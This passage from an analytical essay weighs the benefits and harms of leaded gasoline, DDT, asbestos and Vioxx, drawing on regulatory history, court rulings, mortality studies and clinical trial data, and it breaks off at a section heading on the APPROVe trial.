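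The same paper mentions newer work by Brown and colleagues that links lead in the air between 1960 and 1974 to higher odds of memory problems fifty years later. That result comes from a conference abstract, so it is much weaker evidence than the findings about children.

Drivers could hear that their engines had stopped knocking, but measuring the harm from lead took national blood surveys and decades of research, because a loss of two or three IQ points is not noticeable in any one child. Thompson had worried that the public would instead notice the dangers of lead and overlook its advantages.

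### What lead added

Howard credited lead with the whole gain from high-compression engines, but any fuel that did not knock would have allowed the same compression. Lead might have saved billions of gallons a year compared with gasoline containing no antiknock, but it saved none compared with the benzol blend that Standard was already selling in Baltimore. Lead's advantages were that it was cheap and worked in small amounts.

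Those advantages had some value, and they would have had much more if oil had run short as geologists expected. But supplies turned out to be plentiful in the later 1920s, which weakened the case for accepting a poison to save petroleum. Waiting would have done little harm, since existing cars could run without lead and the company had already stopped selling it.

When leaded gasoline is compared with safer fuels, people who disagree about whether small benefits to many can outweigh serious harm to a few can agree that it was unjustified. A utilitarian would weigh cheaper octane against early deaths and lost intelligence, and reject it. Someone who excludes trivial claims would not let a saving of a cent or two per gallon count against a poisoned child. Although exhaust spread the risk widely, a child growing up beside a busy road had no reason to prefer leaded gasoline to a safer fuel that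 powered the same cars. They would disagree again only if lead had been the only way to prevent a fuel shortage that threatened lives.

Howard asked the conference whether the companies should "throw this thing aside," as though the only other choice was to go on using it. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, had already described a third choice, which was to look for a substitute. During the First World War, British factories coated the fabric of warplanes with a varnish containing a solvent that poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12 of them. Members of Parliament asked about each death, and the Ministry of Munitions set its chemists to work on a replacement. In 1917, when Britain was desperate for planes, the ministry announced that the chemists had found one. Hamilton asked American chemists to do the same for gasoline, but by the late 1930s nearly 90 percent of it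 contained lead. The United States did not ban the sale of leaded gasoline for cars until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

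## DDT and the difference between a product and its uses

Unlike leaded gasoline, which did one job that other fuels could also have done, DDT had several uses. In the 1940s and 1950s it was an unusually cheap and effective way to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria, so its defenders could truthfully say that it had saved millions of lives. But most of the DDT used in the United States went on crops, and the lives it saved in malarial countries did not justify spraying it on cotton in Mississippi.

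### How a sprayed wall stops malaria

After a mosquito bites a person infected with malaria, the parasite needs roughly ten days to two weeks to develop before the mosquito can pass it on. In that time the mosquito bites every few days and, in many species, rests on a nearby wall after each meal. A wall treated with DDT keeps killing mosquitoes for about six months, as the economist John Quiggin and the computer scientist Tim Lambert explained in the British magazine Prospect in 2008.

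The spray often kills a mosquito after it has bitten somebody, so it mainly protects the next person, who may live in another house. It doesn't have to kill every mosquito. Suppose the parasite needs 12 days to develop inside a mosquito, and 90 percent of mosquitoes normally survive each day. Then about 28 percent (0.9^12) live long enough to pass it on. If spraying cuts daily survival to 60 percent, only about 0.2 percent (0.6^12) do. Once new infections become rare and existing patients recover, the parasite can disappear from an area that still has plenty of mosquitoes.

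The World Health Organization (WHO) began a worldwide eradication campaign on this principle in 1955. According to Quiggin and Lambert, Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, went from millions of malaria cases after the Second World War to 29 in 1964. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of DDT from the effects of medicines and better health care, but a fall that large is very hard to explain without the spraying.

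Ceylon's government then declared victory over malaria and stopped using DDT. In 1968 and 1969 the country had half a million malaria cases. It resumed using DDT, but the insecticide worked less and less well, and the country switched to another, malathion, in the mid-1970s.

People still disagree about why malaria returned to Ceylon. Quiggin and Lambert emphasize that local mosquitoes had evolved resistance to DDT because farmers used it heavily, while defenders of DDT emphasize that spraying had stopped. The epidemic began after spraying stopped, so resistance was probably not its main cause, but resistance seems to explain why DDT worked less well when spraying resumed. The American ban explains neither the epidemic nor the weaker results, because it came eight years after Ceylon stopped spraying.

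### Five hundred million lives

The largest figure for DDT's benefit comes from *The Life Sciences*, a 1970 survey of biology by the US National Academy of Sciences. The book says that in little more than two decades DDT had prevented "500 million deaths due to malaria that would otherwise have been inevitable." It introduces the number with "it is estimated" and does not say who made the estimate.

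Over 22 years, 500 million deaths would average almost 23 million a year. Estimates of actual deaths vary widely. Goklany (2010) quotes a commenter who gives a figure of about two million for 1972. *DDT Chronicles*, a collection of blog posts, attributes to the WHO an estimate of five million a year around 1958, falling to about four million by 1963.

Even if deaths were low because DDT worked, the Academy's figure is right only if malaria would have killed 25 to 28 million people a year without it. That is about half as many as died of all causes worldwide, and far more than anyone thinks malaria killed before DDT existed. The WHO campaign also never extended to sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst, so nearly all of the prevented deaths would have had to occur elsewhere.

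*The DDT Ban Turns 30*, from the American Council on Science and Health, a group that defends DDT, credits the pesticide with saving about 100 million lives and calls that estimate conservative. Even that estimate works out to 4.5 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who were dying of malaria. A total in the millions is well supported and one in the tens of millions is possible, but 500 million is not credible.

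### Malaria abroad and cotton at home

In the same paragraph, the Academy's scientists credited DDT with larger harvests as well as less disease. They then sensibly proposed that people give it up only "at such time and in such places" as the gains from doing so would clearly exceed the losses. Applying that rule requires a separate judgment about each place, which can't be made from a worldwide total of lives saved.

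Americans used about 1.35 billion pounds of DDT over three decades, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). Annual use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and fell to just under 12 million by the early 1970s, when over 80 percent went on cotton. Spraying a house with 200 square meters of wall and ceiling takes only 400 grams at the usual dose of two grams per square meter, or 800 grams a year if workers treat it twice. The DDT that American cotton growers used in one year of the early 1970s would have treated about five million such houses for a year.

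Malaria control mattered to DDT manufacturers' business. Exports grew from 12 percent of American production in 1950 to 67 percent in 1969, and the US foreign aid agency and the United Nations bought large quantities for malaria control. But these sales were separate from sales for cotton, so the government could stop the spraying of cotton without stopping the exports.

In *DDT, Human Health and the Environment*, Jukes opposed the campaign for an American ban partly by arguing that DDT had saved millions of people from malaria, typhus and plague. He had some reason to cite this, because by his account the campaigners also wanted to end manufacture and export. The argument is a good reason to keep making and exporting DDT, but it does little to justify spraying it on American crops.

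Suppose that spraying houses saves 1,000 lives, while spraying crops kills 100 people and saves nobody. A manufacturer that adds the two uses together can report a net gain of 900 lives, the same as for product A. A government that bans only the crop spraying still saves the 1,000 lives and also prevents the 100 deaths. Any company whose product has several uses can hide a harmful one this way, including an AI developer that defends a general system by citing the results of a narrow one.

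### The 1972 decision

In January 1971, after a lawsuit by the Environmental Defense Fund, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it intended to cancel every remaining approval for DDT. At the request of 31 companies that made DDT products, it held a seven-month hearing that produced 9,312 pages of transcript.

The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, largely sided with the companies in April 1972. According to *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (Easter, 2020), he concluded that DDT did not threaten people with cancer, mutations or birth defects, and that its usefulness to agriculture outweighed the harm to wildlife. Defenders of DDT often quote his statement that the uses under review did not harm wildlife, but leave out his findings that DDT could harm fish if it went directly into water and that it built up along food chains. He thought cotton farmers should use less DDT as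 replacements appeared, but he did not think the evidence justified a ban. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), he recommended that the agency withdraw all of its cancellations, while Easter counts two that he upheld.

The build-up along food chains can be enormous. The Academy's book gives the example of Clear Lake in California, where DDD, a close chemical relative of DDT, entered the water at 0.02 parts per million. A year later the concentration was 10 parts per million in the plankton, 900 in the fish that ate the plankton and 2,700 in the fish that ate those fish, which is 135,000 times the original concentration in the water.

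William Ruckelshaus, the head of the agency, overruled Sweeney on June 14, 1972. His order appears in *DDT* (1975), EPA's review of the decision. He accepted that DDE, which DDT breaks down into, was thinning the eggshells of some birds. Wild eggs from the DDT era had thinner shells than museum eggs from before it, and birds fed DDE in laboratories also laid thin-shelled eggs. The companies objected that the laboratory doses were unrealistic, but he thought the laboratory and field evidence together were convincing. Later research supported him. By 1975 the number of young ospreys raised each year off Long Island had risen from 4 to 26 as DDE residues declined.

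Ruckelshaus asked what DDT still added on each crop. He thought it added very little on cotton, because other insecticides would protect the crop at a reasonable cost. He did not try to show that DDT had done more harm than good since the 1940s.

His main difficulty was that the substitutes, organophosphates, are more immediately poisonous to the people who handle them. He delayed the ban for six months so that farmers could learn to use the substitutes safely. Many cotton growers already had some experience with these chemicals, since they usually sprayed DDT mixed with one. According to Easter, the agency later estimated that losing DDT cost cotton producers $7.75 million and consumers 2.2 cents each per year.

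Ruckelshaus considered public health a wholly separate category. He compared health officials to doctors, who need a range of treatments, and left DDT available to the officials even though it was seldom their best option by then. On malaria abroad, he repeated an earlier promise that "this Agency will not presume to regulate the felt necessities of other countries."

| Use of DDT | Status after the order |
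|---|---|
| Cotton and nearly all other crops | Illegal after December 31, 1972 |
| A few minor crop uses, such as on onions | Legal for a short time |
| Disease control and quarantine in the US | Legal |
| Export, including for malaria control | Legal |

Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973) reports that the last farm approvals ended in April 1973. The manufacturers went to court to overturn the order, while the Environmental Defense Fund wanted it extended to public health uses. A federal appeals court rejected both challenges in December 1973. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the judges thought the facts might also have supported the opposite decision. Sweeney's view of cotton was therefore not absurd, though the small cost of the ban suggests that Ruckelshaus was right.

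The agency went on judging uses one at a time. In 1974 it let the Forest Service spray DDT against an outbreak of tussock moths, because nothing else seemed to work. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds of it on cotton.

### How farms bred resistant mosquitoes

Spraying crops also made DDT less useful against malaria. In a large population, a few mosquitoes have genes that let them survive the poison. When farmers spray fields, DDT reaches the ditches and pools where young mosquitoes grow, and the survivors produce the next generation. If one mosquito in 100,000 is resistant and spraying kills 90 percent of the others in each generation, the ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes rises tenfold each time, and after five generations about half are resistant. Real populations change less regularly, because spraying misses some places and genes mix when mosquitoes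 breed, but a generation takes only a few weeks, so resistance can still spread quickly.

Robert Desowitz, who wrote *The Malaria Capers*, blamed the resistance on farmers, especially cotton growers, and said antimalarial spraying had not caused it. Easter found this passage in a list of facts compiled by Steven Milloy, one of DDT's most persistent defenders. Desowitz may have gone too far, since spraying walls must also favor resistant mosquitoes. But wall spraying reaches only the adults that rest indoors, while farm spraying can reach young and adult mosquitoes over a whole district.

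Easter's suggestion that Ruckelshaus may have saved millions of lives by reducing this pressure is much less certain. Spraying cotton in Mississippi did not breed resistant mosquitoes in Asia, so the American order could have helped there only if it led other governments to restrict farm use too.

### Did bans cost lives?

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) made the dangers of DDT widely known, and she warned that overuse would make it ineffective against malaria. Her critics later accused her of causing millions of deaths. ACSH blames the American ban for millions of deaths from malaria, and Milloy ran an online "malaria clock" that attributed every malaria death since 1972 to the ban.

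The clock was plainly wrong, since the order did not restrict the use of DDT against malaria anywhere. The order could still have mattered if American factories had closed and foreign health programs had run short of DDT. By the time of the hearing, only one American company, Montrose, still made it. But most American production was already going abroad by 1969, and Montrose kept making DDT for export until 1982.

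A better argument is that donors who paid for malaria control in poor countries sometimes insisted on a different insecticide, even where the government wanted DDT and the evidence favored it. Quiggin and Lambert, who reject the case against Carson, quote Allan Schapira of the WHO as saying this happened. Some people probably died as a result, but as with other deaths from delay, nobody can name them and there is no reliable count. Supporters of DDT also deny that projects in Mexico and Central America have shown that countries can control malaria equally well without it.

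Quiggin and Lambert reply that the eradication campaign failed because people used too much DDT, not too little. They also trace much of the attack on Carson to groups with ties to the tobacco industry, which wanted to discredit health regulation in general. This may explain why the accusation spread, but it doesn't settle whether it was true.

Malaria deaths had fallen to about 880,000 by 2008, and the commenter in Goklany's exchange took this as evidence that the ban had done no harm. Goklany called the analysis badly flawed, and the comparison is weak because deaths might have fallen further with more DDT. DDT should instead be compared with the other methods available at the time, which improved. In 2007 the WHO concluded that long-lasting insecticidal bed nets were more cost-effective than DDT where malaria was common.

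The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, distinguishes between uses of DDT as Ruckelshaus's order did. It forbids DDT on farms but lets governments use it against disease-carrying insects until they have affordable substitutes. The World Wide Fund for Nature had wanted a fixed date for ending all use, but dropped the proposal during the negotiations. At least 11 countries were using DDT against malaria in 2008. By the mid-2020s only a handful still did, mainly India and a few in southern Africa.

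### The risk to people

Evidence about DDT's effects on human health was limited in 1972. Mice that ate large amounts of DDT developed tumors, while studies of exposed workers and volunteers had found no clear harm. Ruckelshaus thought the human studies could not settle the question, because cancer takes many years to appear and almost everyone had some DDT in their body, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans. The classification reflects the strength of the evidence and does not estimate how many cancers DDT has caused.

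This risk is easier to justify for spraying houses than for spraying cotton. A family in a sprayed house may absorb more DDT than most people, but the spraying also protects them from malaria, which may be a far greater danger to a child there. Each member of the family can have good reason to accept the spraying, at least until they can get a bed net that works as well. Americans had nearly 8 parts per million of DDT in their body fat in 1971, according to EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975). The cotton spraying that contributed to this saved each of them about two cents a year.

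### A separate sum for each use

A government deciding which uses of DDT to allow needs to estimate the net social benefit of each use against that use's own baseline. The estimates will change as insects become resistant and substitutes improve.

The sums are separate but not independent, because one use can make another less effective. In the example of the 1,000 lives, suppose spraying crops also breeds enough resistance to make spraying houses half as effective. House spraying would then save 500 people, and crop spraying would still kill 100. The manufacturer could report a net gain of 400 lives, although banning crop spraying would save 600 more.

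## Asbestos and the gap between those protected and those exposed

When health workers sprayed a house with DDT, the family inside took on some risk and gained protection from malaria. Asbestos mostly protected different people from those it endangered. It slowed fires in theaters, schools, ships and homes, while its dust sickened the people who mined it, spun it and wrapped it around pipes.

### The case for a material that doesn't burn

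In *Asbestos and Fire* (2005), the historian Rachel Maines considers the dangers of asbestos against a background of deadly fires. A fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago killed about 600 people in December 1903 after the fire curtain stuck partway down. A school fire in Collinwood, Ohio, killed more than 170 people in 1908, nearly all of them children, and 137 people died when the liner *Morro Castle* burned off New Jersey in 1934.

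Builders could mix asbestos into concrete, hang it as a stage curtain or wrap it around a ship's boiler. The strongest argument for these uses is that fires also kill people who never agreed to the risk, such as children, who cannot choose what their school is made of. Even someone who excludes trivial benefits from the total therefore has to count the lives asbestos saved as well as those it took.

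In *How Asbestos Fell from Grace*, a Science History Institute podcast episode, Kean says that asbestos probably saved millions of lives, far more than it took. His main evidence is that fire deaths fell by 90 percent between 1900 and 1980, when nearly every American building contained it. To have saved a million Americans over those 80 years, asbestos alone would have had to prevent an average of 12,500 deaths a year. But Kean also says that better water systems and other fire-resistant materials later made asbestos unnecessary, and these must have prevented some of the same deaths. He concludes that the balance of good and harm is impossible to measure, which fits the evidence better than his opening claim.

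Many asbestos products had little to do with fire. Companies put asbestos in toothpaste, artificial snow, gutters and beer filters. They also made water mains from asbestos cement, mainly because it was strong and didn't corrode. The fire protection provided by asbestos theater curtains doesn't justify putting asbestos in toothpaste, just as malaria control didn't justify spraying DDT on cotton.

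### Decades between the dust and the disease

Asbestos fibers are thin enough to travel deep into the lungs, and the body cannot clear all of them. The trapped fibers cause asbestosis, a disease in which inflammation and scarring slowly stiffen the lungs and make breathing difficult. They also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen that is very rare in people who have not inhaled asbestos.

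Irving Selikoff, a chest doctor, began treating asbestos workers at his clinic in Paterson, New Jersey, and their poor health alarmed him. Factory owners refused to help him trace others. Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman instead used union records for their largest study, *Mortality Experience of Insulation Workers in the United States and Canada, 1943-1976*. They followed all 17,800 men who belonged to the insulation workers' union on January 1, 1967, and recorded every death over the next ten years. They then calculated how many would have died at the usual rates for white American men of the same ages.

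| Cause of death, 1967–1976 | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1,658.9 | 2,271 |
| Lung cancer | 105.6 | 486 |
| Mesothelioma | Very few | 175 |
| Asbestosis | Very few | 168 |

These expected figures aren't adjusted for smoking, so tobacco may explain some of the extra lung cancers, but not the mesotheliomas. The men also had fewer deaths from heart disease than expected, which would be surprising if they had smoked much more than other men.

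About 570 of the 612 extra deaths were among men who had started the work at least 20 years earlier. Selikoff and colleagues also followed 833 insulators from New York and New Jersey who had started between 1943 and 1962. In their first 20 years on the job, 23 died when 39.8 deaths were expected, because men fit enough for physical work tend to be healthier than average. Between 20 and 34 years after they started, 39 died when 24.8 deaths were expected. An employer who checked the death records after 15 years could have wrongly concluded that the job improved workers' health.

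In *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers*, Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman found that lung cancer was most common 30 to 35 years after a man started work, asbestosis after 40 to 45 years, and mesothelioma later still.

But companies had earlier warnings. By 1918, some insurers were refusing to cover asbestos factory workers. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, describes reports from the 1930s of lung cancer in workers with asbestosis, and in 1943 the German government began compensating workers who had both diseases. The British researcher Richard Doll later followed 113 men who had worked around asbestos for at least 20 years. Eleven died of lung cancer, when fewer than one such death was expected.

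### Who gained and who was exposed

Asbestos protected building owners' property and the people inside from fire, and it earned profits for shareholders. Miners, factory hands, insulators and shipyard workers inhaled most of the dust. They benefited from the fire protection too, but no more than everyone else, and their wages were fair payment for the danger only if they knew about it.

Nellie Kershaw, whose story Kean tells, spun asbestos thread in a factory near Manchester, England, from about the age of 12. She became too ill to work at 31 and died two years later, in 1924. The company refused to compensate her because it feared setting a precedent. Between 1931 and 1948, it paid 140 workers £88,000 in compensation while its shareholders made £7 million, or about £80 for every £1 paid to the workers.

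Kershaw helped make the product, so she was not strictly a third party, but workers' families were. They inhaled dust that workers brought home on their clothes. Kean describes a woman whose husband died of cancer after working in an asbestos plant. Three months later, her adult daughter, who had been a child when he worked there, died of the same disease.

A June 1973 talk by the industry's own spokesman shows how little many people knew. Matthew Swetonic was executive secretary of the Asbestos Information Association/North America, which eight companies had founded in 1970 to present their side to the press and politicians. In *A Presentation Before the Asbestos Textile Institute* (Swetonic, 1973), he told manufacturers there was no doubt that inhaling substantial amounts of asbestos could cause lung disease, including cancer. He had more than 2,000 medical papers on the subject in his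 office.

He then reported what he called good news. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans that the association had paid for, only 22 percent knew that asbestos was a health hazard, and most of those thought it endangered only people who worked with it. He expected the battle over publicity to be won when the press stopped printing anything about asbestos. He called keeping employees informed a "sorely neglected" area and worried that labor unions would reach the workers first. The association's only contribution had been to draft a safety guide, which at least one company had given to its staff.

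Swetonic also estimated that about 25,000 past and present employees had died or would die of asbestos disease, 80 percent of them in the insulation trades. He credited asbestos with "protecting lives and property" but did not estimate how many lives it saved. A company or trade group that defends a product by its total benefit should at least have estimates of both the deaths it causes and the lives it saves.

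Swetonic's forecast of deaths was probably far too low. Selikoff had projected 340,000 deaths, assuming that a million workers would die of asbestos diseases at the rate insulators did. Swetonic reasonably objected that insulators had been hit unusually hard, and argued that the workforce estimate was five times too high. But low estimates put American asbestos deaths in the twentieth century at about 300,000, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023). The three figures cover somewhat different groups, but Selikoff's crude method came much closer than the industry's.

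### Profits first, victims later

Suppose a company opened an insulation plant in 1945 and closed it in 1970. Its shareholders would have collected 25 years of dividends before most of the deaths occurred. By the time the victims sued, many of those shareholders would have sold their shares or died, and the victims could usually seek compensation only from the company.

Victims also had to work out which company to sue. Fewer than 10 percent of insulators stayed with one employer for their whole careers, and a man with mesothelioma might have handled dozens of brands 40 years earlier. Some exposures were brief. *Vermiculite, Respiratory Disease, and Asbestos Exposure in Libby, Montana* reports that 1,672 people who worked with a mineral contaminated by asbestos stayed an average of four years, though those who died of mesothelioma had stayed an average of 10.8.

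Kean puts the cost of the resulting lawsuits at $70 billion. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still operating, and dozens of other firms followed. In bankruptcy, the companies put money into trusts that pay present and future victims. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that such trusts had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims since 1988. That averages roughly $5,300 a claim, although one person can claim from several trusts, and cancer claims pay much more than claims for mild scarring. The payments came decades after the exposure, too late to give anyone a reason to accept the risk.

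### Counting the lives that a ban would save

In 1989 EPA issued a ban on nearly all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $4 million a life.

The ban was expected to save only two hundred lives, although the agency had estimated in 1986 that asbestos caused between 3,300 and 12,000 cancers every year. Most people with these cancers had inhaled the dust decades earlier, so a ban could not help them. It could prevent only new exposures, and by 1989 companies had already abandoned many asbestos products.

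Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith went through the agency's figures one product at a time.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of ban, $ millions | Cost per life, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
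| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

Brakes and similar parts accounted for almost three-quarters of the lives saved, at a much lower cost per life. Consumer prices have risen about 2.6-fold since 1989, so the whole ban would cost roughly $6 million to $10 million per life in today's money, well below the $14.2 million value per life that the Department of Transportation uses. The cost would be slightly above that value for gaskets and many times above it for pipe. A regulator can use a favorable total to hide a part of a ban that isn't worth its cost, just as a manufacturer can use one to hide a harmful use of its product. Smith observed in a footnote that toothpicks would probably kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, more than twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

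The judges also objected that EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the 1976 law behind the ban, and had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve. The act required the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, so EPA had to show that weaker measures would not be enough.

Another objection was that substitutes for asbestos could also cause deaths. Makers of plastic pipe use vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, and EPA had estimated that plants in that industry might cause as many as 20 deaths a year. Replacement brakes were a greater worry. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes, but older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and a coauthor of a study commissioned by EPA warned that skidding accidents could outweigh any gain in health. Smith wrote that "a death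 is a death," whether asbestos or its substitute causes it, but the agency had declined to weigh these risks.

This part of the ruling is hard to fault. If the makers of leaded gasoline should compare it with the best alternative, regulators should also consider what people will use instead of asbestos. The judges required EPA only to consider credible evidence that substitutes are dangerous, not to test every possible one.

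Rothschild concludes from the agency's archives that EPA could have justified its asbestos ban on cost-benefit grounds but had left out much of the benefit. She therefore disagrees with critics who saw the ruling as proof that the law was hopeless if it couldn't support a ban on something so deadly. EPA staff opposed putting a money value on life. They left most deaths outside the workplace out of their calculations, although an early estimate put the risk to city dwellers at 1 in 100,000. Rothschild calculates that including this risk would have added 1,750 deaths to an earlier agency count of 2,279 among workers. The agency's calculations also ended at the year 2000, though the judges noted that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than 30 years after that.

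The delay before people fall ill also distorted the argument. Analysts usually discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less the later they come. The Office of Management and Budget wanted EPA to discount future cancer cases at 10 percent a year. At that rate, preventing 17 deaths in 30 years' time counts for about as much as preventing one today. EPA eventually used 3 percent, which lowers the 17 to two or three. The judges fairly pointed out that discounting the costs but not the lives would skew the comparison. Still, at 10 percent, a product that kills slowly looks much safer than one that kills the same number of people at once.

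EPA never reissued the ban. According to Rothschild, the reasons were mainly political, and for decades the agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law. The ruling did leave in place the ban on new uses of asbestos and on products that had already left the market.

### The 2024 ban and its survival

In 2016 Congress changed the law to make EPA ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. In March 2024 the agency used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The ban covers replacement brakes, several kinds of gaskets, brake blocks for oil drilling, and the filters that some plants use to make chlorine. Companies have from several months to several years to comply, depending on the use.

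EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but gave up that July. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them. The judges therefore never decided whether the ban was lawful. Two months earlier, another panel had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*. A better-prepared challenge to the asbestos ban might have succeeded.

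People who wanted a stricter rule also lost. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains that the steelworkers' union described thousands of workers who handle asbestos gaskets but did not name one. A firefighters' union cited government data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the judges called its claim of increased risk too speculative. People who have inhaled asbestos may wait decades for proof that it has harmed them. The ban does not cover other types of asbestos or remove what builders installed long ago. Kean cites an EPA estimate that 700,000 American buildings still contain asbestos, and leaving it undisturbed is usually safer than tearing it out.

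### Fire safety with fewer deaths

Companies could have protected many of these workers without giving up the fire protection, most simply by leaving asbestos out of products that didn't need it. Builders had alternatives for insulation. Selikoff and colleagues note that insulators were already using rock wool in the early twentieth century and that glass fiber became common from the Second World War onward. After 1972, builders used much less asbestos insulation in new construction. Asbestos was harder to replace in some other products. Even in 1989, EPA exempted its use in rocket engines and battery separators because the agency knew of no good substitute.

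Where asbestos was necessary, employers could have kept the dust down. Selikoff and colleagues estimated that insulators had inhaled air with 4 to 12 fibers per milliliter, 40 to 120 times the present US limit of 0.1. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* cites a government estimate that exposure at the legal limit over a working life would still kill seven workers in every 1,000. By comparison, the insulators had 34 extra deaths per 1,000 men in only ten years.

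*Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories*, a study of Russian chrysotile workers, offers some evidence that dust controls help. Among men employed before 1975, factory workers died of lung cancer more often than the other workers. Among those hired later, the two groups had similar risks, which the researchers think is likely due to better dust control. The study doesn't show that the later jobs were safe, because it compared these men with others in the same industry. Men with the heaviest dust exposure still had more lung cancer than the general population.

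Other precautions would have cost little. Employers could have told workers about the findings in the medical papers, supplied masks, and washed work clothes at the plant so that the dust didn't reach workers' children. None of these steps would have reduced the fire protection asbestos provided. Fire safety is therefore a good argument for some uses of asbestos in the early twentieth century, with strict dust control and honest warnings. But it does not justify the way companies actually made and sold asbestos, because the same fire protection was possible with much less dust.

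The other products divided benefits and risks differently. Leaded gasoline exposed nearly everyone to lead, including people who never drove, and DDT sprayed on cotton left residues in people who gained almost nothing from it. Patients who took Vioxx for pain bore the risk of a heart attack themselves.

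## Vioxx: fewer stomach bleeds, more heart attacks

Researchers ran trials of Vioxx, the painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, and counted both stomach bleeds and heart attacks. Nobody ran a trial to find out how many lives DDT or asbestos saved. The Vioxx counts are good enough to calculate net benefit properly, but the result depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a heart attack, and on which patients take the drug.

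### Why the drug should spare the stomach

Many people with arthritis take painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen for years. These drugs block both forms of an enzyme called cyclooxygenase. COX-1 helps keep the stomach lining healthy, while COX-2 makes substances that cause pain and swelling in inflamed tissue. The drugs therefore relieve pain but can also cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues) cites an estimate that such complications put more than 100,000 Americans in the hospital each year and kill 16,500. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and largely leaves COX-1 alone, so it should relieve pain with less damage to the stomach.

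But blocking only COX-2 may also promote clots. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) explains that platelets, the blood cells that clump together to form clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes platelets clump and blood vessels narrow. COX-2 helps make prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. Vioxx reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane, so clots can form more easily, and a clot in a heart artery can cause a heart attack. This explanation is plausible, but only trials could establish how many heart attacks, if any, the drug would cause.

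### The VIGOR trial

In 1999 Bombardier's team enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in a Merck-sponsored trial called VIGOR. Half took naproxen at a standard dose. The others took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for long-term use. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The typical patient stayed in the trial for nine months.

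Vioxx and naproxen relieved arthritis equally well. Ulcers, bleeds and other confirmed stomach events affected 121 people on naproxen and 56 on Vioxx. At those rates, giving about 41 people Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would spare one of them a stomach event.

Heart attacks were more common with Vioxx, affecting about 0.4 percent of patients, compared with 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen. Karha and Topol say the published figures were too low because the researchers had not planned for such events and reported them incompletely. In each group, 0.2 percent of patients died from heart and circulatory disease, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference in deaths.

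Some of the heart attacks might have been avoidable. The trial excluded anyone taking aspirin, which helps prevent clots. Four percent of the participants had a medical history that called for aspirin, and they suffered 38 percent of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference between the drugs was small enough to be due to chance.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Merck argued that Vioxx had not caused the extra heart attacks and that naproxen had prevented some in the comparison group. Naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets, so it could plausibly work a little like aspirin. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial alone could not rule this out.

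But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about three of every four heart attacks. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and estimated that it reduced heart attacks by 14 percent. On that estimate, patients taking a painkiller with no effect on the heart would have had about 1.16 times (1/0.86) as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. Vioxx patients in VIGOR had about four times as many. Studies that Merck had funded tended to show more protection from naproxen than the others did.

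For a patient choosing between Vioxx and naproxen, Vioxx meant a higher chance of a heart attack, whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The argument over which explanation was right mattered much more to anyone comparing Vioxx with no treatment.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

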